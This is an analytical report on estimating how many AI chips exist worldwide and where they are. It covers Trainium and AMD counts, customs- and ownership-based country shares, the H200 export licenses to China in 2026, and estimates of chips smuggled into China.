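Amazon makes its Trainium chips mainly for its own data centers, so they can't be counted from sales to outside buyers. Epoch AI first estimated the number from two sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that New Carlisle held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips and Madison about 320,000 at the end of 2025. To reach a total, Epoch AI also had to estimate the share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips that were at these sites (70 to 85%) and the share of all Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used (60 to 90%).

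This calculation gives about 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch AI first published a total of 2.5 million in January 2026, and wrote in a note in the dataset that it was relatively confident the true number was above 2 million. In February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

The original figure was 1.8 times too high, even though the two sites are large and well documented. If the site estimates are right, those sites held about three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, more than Epoch AI had assumed. The equipment in the largest data centers gives a good minimum, but estimating the total also requires knowing how much equipment is elsewhere.

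The 1.4 million figure is ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running. It also excludes other Amazon chips. Estimates of the number of older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, but these chips are so weak that even 1 million would provide only about a fifth of the compute in Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI lacked evidence on the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, and left it out.

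AMD reports combined revenue for its Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors, but it has disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. Its main AI chip that year was the MI300X. At $12,500 each, the middle of the MI300X's price range, $5 billion comes to about 400,000 chips, or roughly half a million H100e. AMD has made no comparable disclosure for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips brought in 25 to 40% of AMD's data center revenue in the second quarter of that year, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. An error of that size has little effect on an estimate of the world total.

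### Whether the industry could have made that many chips

Every advanced chip needs silicon, packaging and memory, and only a few companies supply them, so researchers can check chip counts without relying on the designers' revenue. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch AI estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used of three components in 2024 and 2025: TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers, HBM, and CoWoS, a TSMC packaging process that joins the dies to the memory. Epoch AI calculates how much of each component its chip counts would require and compares the result with industry estimates of supply. It assigns components to the quarter in which manufacturers used them, which is earlier than the quarter in which the chips were sold.

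Memory supply could help resolve the Blackwell discrepancy. The model's 2.54 million chips contain about 540 million gigabytes of memory, and 3 million chips with the same mix of chip types would contain about 640 million. If memory makers could not have supplied the extra 100 million gigabytes, the higher count would probably be too high.

The check is strongest for the scarcest component. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and HBM limited AI chip production in 2025, while logic dies did not. An inflated chip count would therefore exceed the supply of packaging and HBM first, and could still fit within the supply of logic dies. A count that is too low would pass on all three. Because the supply figures are also estimates, agreement within about 10% is about the best one can expect.

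Trainium2 offers some evidence that the approach works. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI estimated that about 1.1 million were delivered in 2025. A count based on satellite images of finished buildings was much further from this estimate.

### The world total and its growth

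Epoch AI estimates that designers sold AI chips totaling about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. The total includes chips from Huawei and Cambricon, whose sales must be estimated from different evidence. In a separate article, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies a stock of slightly under 7 million H100e at the end of 2024.

An older figure of 15 million, still cited, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026), which put the total at "more than 15 million" in early January 2026. Nvidia had then published results only through October, so the total left out the end of a year of very fast growth.

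Growth was fastest in 2023, when quarterly sales of compute increased roughly sixfold in a year as Nvidia's H100 went into mass production. Epoch AI last updated its sales data on November 24, 2026, but the latest estimate of the trend is still the 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024 reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July 2026.

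Some of Epoch AI's pages instead give a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. That rate describes the accumulated stock since 2022, including the surge of 2023, so it is a poor guide to growth in 2026.

If the stock has kept doubling every nine months, it grew from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 40 million by the end of September 2026, though this is an extrapolation rather than a count of chips. For TPUs, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the previous quarter. Measured in H100e, those shipments were more than twice the total of all the TPUs that Google had bought from late 2022 through 2024.

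### Missing designers, uninstalled chips and old chips

The total of 20 million omits several smaller designers, which Epoch AI believes account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If so, including them would raise the total to at most about 22 million. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100, which would have added only about 1% to the world total. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. Microsoft and the startup Cerebras have published little about how many chips they have made. The 10% limit rests partly on the assumption that people in the industry would have noticed another designer as big as AMD, which seems fair.

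Installation delays are a larger problem when estimating how much compute is running. In its work on who uses AI chips, Epoch AI assumes a lag of several months between Nvidia's sales and deployment. This lag matters because the stock is growing quickly. When the stock doubles every nine months, a three-month lag leaves about a fifth of all chips sold so far not yet running, and a six-month lag leaves more than a third. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been in use with the shorter lag and fewer than 13 million with the longer one.

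Retired chips matter even less than steady growth of 2.5-fold a year would suggest, because sales grew faster than that over much of the period. According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 made up only about 8% of the total at the end of 2025, half the share that steady growth would imply. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely. If every chip failed after exactly three years, only those sold in 2022 would have failed by the end of 2025. They amounted to about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the total.

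## Assigning chips to countries

Sales figures show roughly how many AI chips exist, but seldom which country they ended up in. To locate them, analysts follow shipments through customs, work out which companies bought the chips, or add up the data centers they know about. Estimates of the United States' share of the world's AI compute range from 71 to 75%. Estimates for China range from just over 5% to 15%, so the choice of method can almost triple its estimated share.

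### Billing addresses in company accounts

For the fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia divided its revenue by country according to customers' billing addresses, so these figures don't reliably show where its chips went. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because many customers handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere.

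Nvidia's accounts assign revenue by billing address, which shows which legal entity pays for the chips but not where they are installed. By this measure, Singapore bought more Nvidia hardware than China and Hong Kong, which together made up 13% of revenue, and the United States accounted for only 47%. Taiwan's 16% is misleading for a different reason, since companies there buy chips to build into servers that they then sell abroad. Billing addresses may still be useful to an investigator tracing a suspicious sale.

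### Customs records

A customs declaration is better evidence because it records what the goods are and which country they are entering. The shares Epoch AI reports, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, come from its customs-based AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026.

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, and the explorer makes use of this, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US alone takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening its lead over China"). Even a die from a factory in another country has to pass through Taiwan before it becomes a usable chip. Taiwan's exports are therefore a good place to start counting. In outline, a customs-based estimate works like this:

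**Compute added in a country = (imports of AI hardware − re-exports) × compute per dollar + domestic production**

Each term is difficult to measure, starting with the imports. Customs services classify goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit product codes, and it has no code for AI chips. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, settled on three codes that cover most of the relevant hardware:

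| Code | Official category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia DGX, a complete server |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX, the board that holds a server's AI chips |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Graphics cards |

All three codes also include goods unrelated to AI, such as ordinary servers and gaming cards. The United States has a narrower, ten-digit code for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far too small to match the number of chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. They suggest that most GPUs arrive inside servers or on cards, so importers declare them under other codes. This may help explain why the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) describes US chip trade with Taiwan as roughly balanced, even though American companies depend on Taiwan for their AI chips.

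Counting only bare processors would give a misleading picture of where chips end up. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, the largest importers of processors in 2023 were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, which together took more than half of the world's $304 billion in imports. Hong Kong ranked first because it re-exports so many chips.

Adding up the three broader codes is an improvement, but the raw import shares are still far from Epoch AI's shares. The monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* add up to $322 billion of imports worldwide for January to July 2025. The United States accounted for 40% of this, and China and Hong Kong together for 25%. Part of the difference comes from non-AI goods and from double counting, since a component that crosses two borders on its way to a data center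 appears twice in the world total. Chinese buyers also got less compute per dollar, because Nvidia cut the speed of its export-compliant chips by much more than their price.

### One shipment under two codes

The exporting and importing countries both record each shipment, so analysts can compare the two records. For the first seven months of 2025, the Federal Reserve data show $59.4 billion of US imports from Taiwan under the three codes and $61.5 billion of Taiwanese exports to the United States, a difference of less than 4%.

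The Taiwanese and American records match much less well for individual codes than for the totals. Under 8471.80, Taiwan recorded $32.7 billion of exports and the United States only $8.8 billion of imports. American customs put most of the difference under the other two codes. A study that relied on 8471.80 alone would get a result almost four times as high from Taiwanese records as from American ones. Adding the codes together, as de Soyres and colleagues do, avoids most of this error. The matching totals make the recorded value of the goods more credible, but they can't show how much of it was AI hardware.

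Two countries' totals can also differ because someone is hiding the trade. This may have happened between Malaysia and China. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China.

### Assembly and re-exports

In early 2025, less than half of US imports under the three codes came directly from Taiwan. Much of the rest came through countries that assemble servers, above all Mexico. Mexico's imports of these goods rose from $10 billion in the first seven months of 2024 to $21 billion in the same months of 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, the United States bought about 82% of what Mexico exported under the codes.

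An estimate that credited Mexico with everything it imported would place a large stock of American chips there. Subtracting the value of Mexico's exports would make the estimate too low, because a finished server is worth more than its imported parts, and the result could even be negative. The analyst has to count chips at a single stage, such as when they leave Taiwan, and use later trade only to determine where they went.

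Hong Kong is a different problem because it belongs to China but has its own customs service. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. They equal 600,000 H100e, a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Whether they count as Chinese depends on whether the analyst uses the national border or the customs border. Since they aren't running anywhere, listing them separately would be more informative than including them in China's total or leaving them out.

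Customs records do not include chips that China both makes and uses, because those chips never cross a border. Epoch AI adds them from its production data, so the 10% figure is only partly based on trade records. An error in the production estimate would make the Chinese share wrong even if the customs records were accurate.

### From dollars to compute

Customs records give the value of a shipment but not the model of chip inside, so the same import figure can represent nearly twice as much compute depending on the model. Suppose a country imports $4 billion of AI servers. If they are B200 racks at about $3.35 million each, they contain about 86,000 chips, or 215,000 H100e. If they are H100 servers, at about $34,500 per chip including the rest of the machine, they contain 116,000 H100e.

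Analysts can reduce the effect of errors in assumed chip prices by taking the world total from sales data and using customs records only to divide it among countries. A price error then cancels out if it affects every country equally, but it doesn't for China, because US rules have kept its mix of chip models different from other countries'.

何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The same article puts the US share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its figures deserve some caution, but they fit the general pattern of a growing American lead.

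If the 78% is right, the US share must have been lower at the end of 2025 than the 72% that Epoch AI reported in October 2026. It would have been about 68%, assuming that the 72% covers chips delivered up to the middle of 2026 and that the world's stock doubled every nine months. The 68% is therefore the better figure to compare with other estimates for the end of 2025.

### Ownership

Epoch AI's ownership data divide its estimates of worldwide chip sales among major owners, without regard to national borders. The division draws on company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own research on large data centers. The estimates of Nvidia's sales cover data center GPUs but not gaming cards, although Epoch AI notes that some AI developers use those as well. Customs code 8473.30 includes gaming cards, so the customs and ownership methods cover different sets of products.

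American ownership is concentrated in five hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that their share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone held about 25%, equivalent to 5 million H100s, and the other four averaged 11 or 12% each. The Chinese companies held just over 5%, a share that had fallen over time.

This concentration makes American compute easier to estimate, because five listed companies publish accounts and their spending limits how many chips they can have bought. It also means that an error about one company has a large effect. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million H100e, but Epoch AI's interval for them runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million range is larger than the total for all Chinese companies in the ownership data, which is just over 1 million H100e.

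The remaining 24% of the world's compute belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, other businesses and research organizations. Some of it is in "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than governments appear to own most of the hardware, according to Epoch AI.

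Some of the five companies' chips, such as Oracle's in Malaysia, are outside the United States. If half of the remaining 24% of the world's compute is in the United States, and the country had 68% of the total at the end of 2025, then the five companies had 56% at American sites and 15% abroad, which would put about a fifth of their compute abroad. The one-half figure is a guess, but the foreign share has to be substantial unless nearly all the other owners' chips are outside the United States.

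The same gap between headquarters and territory appears throughout the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes that a government has control. For AI chips, the 71% measures what American companies own, and the US government may have less power over the chips located in other countries, where local law also applies.

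The smuggled chips missing from China's share still count toward the world total because Nvidia sold them. The ownership data list them under the declared buyer or among the unnamed owners. Correcting the error would move compute from other countries to China without changing the total.

### Lists of known clusters

The remaining method is to count the systems that researchers can identify, without using sales data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through automated web searches, existing lists and company announcements. To be included, a system had to be on a single campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips.

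The United States had about 75% of the listed performance and China 15%, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is nevertheless broadly representative. It would be if the missing 80 to 90% were divided among countries in about the same way, but there are good reasons to doubt that.

A list like this contains the systems that somebody chose to publicize. American companies announce large clusters to attract customers and investors. A Chinese operator with smuggled chips has good reason not to disclose them, and one with legal chips may want to avoid the attention of US regulators. The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues used as a source, relies on voluntary submissions. They acknowledge that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but conclude that this hasn't affected their coverage.

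Later data from the same project make that conclusion hard to accept for 2025. The Federal Reserve's tables, which use Epoch AI's cluster data, show China's listed capacity growing by just 3% between December 2024 and July 2025, while American capacity grew by 52%. From January to July 2025, China and Hong Kong imported $80 billion of goods under the three customs codes. Much of that was surely not AI hardware, but it seems more likely that the list missed new Chinese clusters than that construction almost stopped.

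The list's 15% share for China could be far off. If the list included Chinese systems half as often as those in other countries, China's true share would be about 26%. If it included them twice as often, the true share would be 8%. The second case is possible despite the secrecy of Chinese operators, because the list also misses a lot of American compute. Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own use and rarely discloses where they are, so Pilz and colleagues have little information about them. By the end of 2025, TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute. A list that omitted all of them but was otherwise representative would show China at 15% when its true share was 12%.

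The shares also depend on which entries are counted. For March 2025, the Federal Reserve's tables imply about 65% for the United States and 20% for China, compared with 75% and 15% in the original paper. Pilz and colleagues included only confirmed systems they were highly certain about, while the Federal Reserve's staff used a version of the data from nine months later. Either difference could explain the gap. A single large site can also shift the shares; China's listed capacity doubled in March 2024 alone.

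The 75% and 15% are therefore best treated as shares of the clusters known in early 2025. The world's stock of AI chips has probably quadrupled since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes a newer Epoch AI list, which in July 2026 had more than 60 sites operating or under construction. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100e, which Liang puts at 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three of the sites were in China. Coverage has improved, but a list of the largest sites still can't show how much compute is in smaller ones.

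### Which method answers which question

The table includes data on who uses the chips, which Epoch AI collects separately for individual developers such as OpenAI.

| Question | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Customs records plus domestic production | US 72%, China about 10% (October 2026) | Broad product codes, false declarations |
| Which companies own them? | Allocating sales to buyers | Five US companies 71%, Chinese companies just over 5% (end of 2025) | Omits smuggled chips, ignores location |
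| Which large sites can outsiders identify? | Lists of clusters | US about 75%, China 15% of listed performance (March 2025) | Covers 10 to 20% of the world total |
| Who runs models on them? | Developers' use of compute | No national shares | Covers individual developers only |
| Who receives the bill? | Company accounts | Singapore 18% of Nvidia's revenue (year to January 2025) | Says little about where the chips went |

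## Legal chip exports to China and the license records

China's legal imports are the easiest part of its stock to estimate because they came from listed companies that report their sales. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated these imports at about 460,000 H100e, based mostly on Epoch AI's sales data. That is a quarter of its estimate for all compute in China. ChinaTalk gives a 90% chance that the true figure for legal imports is between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e.

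The count leaves out Nvidia's H200, which began to reach China in 2026 under US export licenses. License records have since become public, but they cover many more chips than Nvidia delivered.

### Legal imports by chip

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,800 | 62,400 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,100 | 38,200 |
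| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,400 | 116,400 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,400 | 223,700 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

The H20 accounts for 76% of the chips but 48% of the compute. Its share would be far larger if measured by memory bandwidth. The H800 accounts for 6% of the chips and 25% of the compute, all from about one year of sales.

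Nvidia sold the A800, H800 and H20 only in China, so its sales of these chips equal China's purchases. The H20 count is easy to reproduce from figures that Epoch AI collected. Analysts put 2024 sales at about 1 million chips. Nvidia then sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter ending in April 2025, or 404,000 chips at about $11,400 each. Neither figure covers January 2025, which adds another 90,000 at the previous year's monthly pace, for a total of about 1.5 million. This calculation takes very few assumptions, but it isn't an independent check because Epoch AI used the same reports.

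The A800 and H800 are harder to separate, because Epoch AI has to divide about 20% of Nvidia's sales in that period between them. The division hardly affects the amount of compute, because an A800 cost about $10,000 and an H800 about $30,000, or roughly $30,000 per H100e for either chip. The assumed price level matters more. Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800, while one report gave street prices of up to $69,000. If the true average was at either end of Epoch AI's range, the H800 count would be off by 15 to 20%, or about 20,000 H100e.

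Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so the analyst also has to estimate China's share of the sales, and billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips went. Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022, a year and a half after the A100 began shipping. Uncertainty about the A100 can't explain the full width of ChinaTalk's interval, although ChinaTalk attributes most of it to this chip. If China had bought no A100s, the total would still be 400,000 H100e, slightly above the bottom of the interval. Reaching the top by changing only the A100 count would take about 540,000 A100s, 2.7 times the central estimate.

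ChinaTalk's conversion rate for AMD's MI308X looks too high. It describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts each one as 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's value. A chip that fast would have a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the US control threshold of 4,800, so AMD could not have sold it freely. If the MI308X was just under the threshold, the 32,500 chips come to less than 10,000 H100e, and the estimate of China's legal imports falls by about 12,000 H100e, or less than 3%.

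ChinaTalk's H20 count ends in April 2025, when the United States began to require an export license for the chip. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, China then barred the H20 and told companies to favor Huawei's chips. The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale.

### The volume cap in the January 2026 rule

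President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this in January with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. It also limited the volume of each product:

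**TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers in the United States**

For each chip model, the cap allows China one chip for every two that American customers have received since the model's launch. Nvidia had sold roughly 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s for American customers, the H200 cap would have been 2 million. The real cap was probably well below that, although later American sales would have raised it.

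The rule eases licensing only for exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States and pay a 25% duty before exporting them, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment. An H200 bound for Tencent first appears in customs data as an American import.

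### What BIS had approved by May 2026

Nvidia announced its first H200 license in February. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) describes the license as covering a small number of chips. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200s had been sent. In early May, Senator Chris Coons wrote to Lutnick to ask how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had shipped, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).

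On November 19, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a BIS table dated May 11. According to the table, companies had applied to export 3,444,160 AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that governs the licensing system.

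The committee singled out four buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these make up 31% of the total.

The approved total roughly fits what the press reported in May. Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026) cites a Reuters report that ten companies could buy up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all, either directly from Nvidia or through intermediaries such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Tencent's 150,000 is exactly twice the reported limit. Tencent may have held one approval to buy directly and another to buy through an intermediary. If both approvals were for the same order, the approved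 total counts those chips twice.

The approvals cover both Nvidia and AMD chips, so converting them to H100e requires an assumption about the mix of models. If all the chips were H200s, they would equal about 880,000 H100e. The rule's performance ceiling allows at most 1.33 H100e per chip, so the total can't exceed 1.17 million if every chip complied. Every 100,000 H20s in place of H200s would lower the estimate by about 85,000 H100e. Most of the chips were probably H200s, so 880,000 is a reasonable central estimate. It is nearly twice the total that China had legally imported by the end of 2025.

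None of the approved chips belonged in an estimate of China's stock at the time. BIS had marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and the documents do not confirm any deliveries.

The volume cap also helps explain why BIS approved so much less than companies requested. If nearly all the requests were for H200s, approving them in full would have required Nvidia to ship 6.9 million H200s to American customers first, far more than it had made. Even the approved number would have required about 1.8 million, nearly half of all the Hopper chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. The approvals may therefore already have been close to the most the cap allowed.

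### From approval to delivery

After Washington approved the sales, the main obstacle was Beijing. Each purchase also needed permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

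The first sizable deliveries came in August. The Financial Times found that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, although each had US permission to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, and told them they could ship to Hong Kong.

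Hong Kong was almost the only place left for ByteDance to send its licensed H200s. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so ByteDance couldn't simply send the chips to Malaysia. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there were eligible for licenses, while China's own customs border kept them out of the mainland. But Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. A licensed chip could therefore be exported to Chinese territory and sit unused.

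Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November. Nvidia then disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. It said it had stopped shipping them and had included no such sales in its forecast for the next quarter.

### How many chips $2.4 billion bought

Nvidia didn't say how many chips the $2.4 billion covered, but dividing the revenue by the price per chip gives an estimate, as it did for worldwide sales. Epoch AI's 2025 price range for Hopper chips, $22,000 to $30,000, gives about 80,000 to 109,000 chips. The $25,000 average implied by Jensen Huang's figures gives 96,000.

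The true number is more likely to be in the lower half of the range. Epoch AI's prices also cover the H100, which costs less to make than the H200, and some of the revenue may have come from complete servers. Nvidia may also have charged extra to cover the duty. Adding 25% to a price of $25,000 gives $31,250, which would lower the estimate to 77,000 chips. The sales probably added 75,000 to 110,000 H100e to China's legal imports. Earlier licensed sales can't have added much, given Kessler's testimony in July.

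These sales are hard to reconcile with the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. At $25,000 each, those chips would have brought Nvidia $15 billion, more than six times what it reported. They would also have had to arrive within four months, because Kessler had put the number in Hong Kong close to zero in mid-July.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of them. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If Nvidia later moved these to Hong Kong without completing the sales, they and the roughly 100,000 chips it did sell would total about 600,000. This is a guess based on two press figures, and the 600,000 could also be wrong or include chips stored elsewhere. In any case, the revenue is firmer evidence of what Chinese companies had bought.

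The table adds each 2026 figure separately to the 463,000 H100e that China had already imported, counting each chip as one H100e.

| Stage | Date | Chips | China's legal imports if all of them count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | By May 11, 2026 | 3,444,160 | 3.9 million H100e |
| Licensed | By May 11, 2026 | 879,868 | 1.3 million |
| Sold by Nvidia | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | 80,000–109,000 | 540,000–570,000 |
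| Stored in Hong Kong | Early November 2026 | about 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| Delivered to the mainland | By November 2026 | about 10,000 each for several companies | roughly 500,000 |
| Installed | No published count | Unknown | Unknown |

An estimate of China's stock should count chips sold, since the figures for the rest of the stock are also based on sales or shipments. This gives about 550,000 H100e of legal imports as of late October 2026, of which perhaps 50,000 had not reached the mainland.

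### What license records leave out

License records are most useful as an upper limit. Nvidia can't legally ship more H200s to China than BIS has approved, so legal shipments under the approvals in the May table can't exceed about 880,000. Actual shipments could be lower, because a license doesn't require anyone to buy the chips. The table ends on May 11, and any later approvals would raise the limit.

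Requests are a worse measure than approvals because an applicant that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and two suppliers may apply to serve the same customer. The 3.4 million requested therefore can't be taken as a measure of Chinese demand.

The license records also can't be used to check ChinaTalk's historical count. Nvidia sold the A100, A800, H800 and H20 while they were outside the controls, so it needed no license and BIS had no application to record. Revenue and prices remain the best evidence for nearly all of the 463,000 H100e.

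The company named on a license may not be the one that will use the chips. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Beijing company that the Commerce Department cleared to assemble H200 servers. Its office was empty, and it had ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist. An assembler sells its servers to others, so even an accurate license might not identify the data center where they end up. Mast's committee also says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. These cases call for caution about the names in the table, but they don't change the number of approved chips.

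License files are normally confidential because they contain information that companies keep from competitors. An application for H200s must list the number of chips already shipped to American customers, the buyer's security arrangements and any Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely. The Export Control Reform Act generally shields such material from the public. However, according to the office of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, the Commerce Department must give it to Congress when the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks for it.

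Mast used his powers under the same act to publish the table, a step that Reuters called unusual. Researchers can't count on regular releases, and this one came six months after the table's date. By then Nvidia had made its deliveries and stopped.

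## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the compute inside China. Epoch AI is 90% confident that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had entered the country in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, whereas the top of ChinaTalk's range for legal imports is less than one and a half times the bottom.

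Epoch AI makes two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale. The evidence of diversion comes from prosecutors and journalists outside China, who find chips that have left the legal supply chain. The evidence of resale comes from dealers in China, where selling such chips is not illegal, who advertise them and talk to reporters. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so in principle the two estimates should agree.

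### Adding up the known cases

The diversion estimate starts with chips that, according to an indictment or a press investigation, went missing or went to China:

**Smuggled compute = sum over cases of (alleged compute × share that reached China) × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate**

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that has become public. Epoch AI's list for 2024 and 2025 contains twelve cases, and two of them make up nearly 90% of the compute. The last column of the table uses the middle of Epoch AI's range for each large case and, for simplicity, counts the small cases in full.

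| Case | Chips | Alleged H100e | Share that reached China | H100e at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | 141,000 | 50–100% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 0–100% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to an intermediary company, which sent them on to China. The indictment gives a value for the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of them arrived. If those servers held the same mix of chips as the rest, they come to about 29,000 H100e. But prosecutors allege that most of the intermediary's servers went to China, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at half of those servers.

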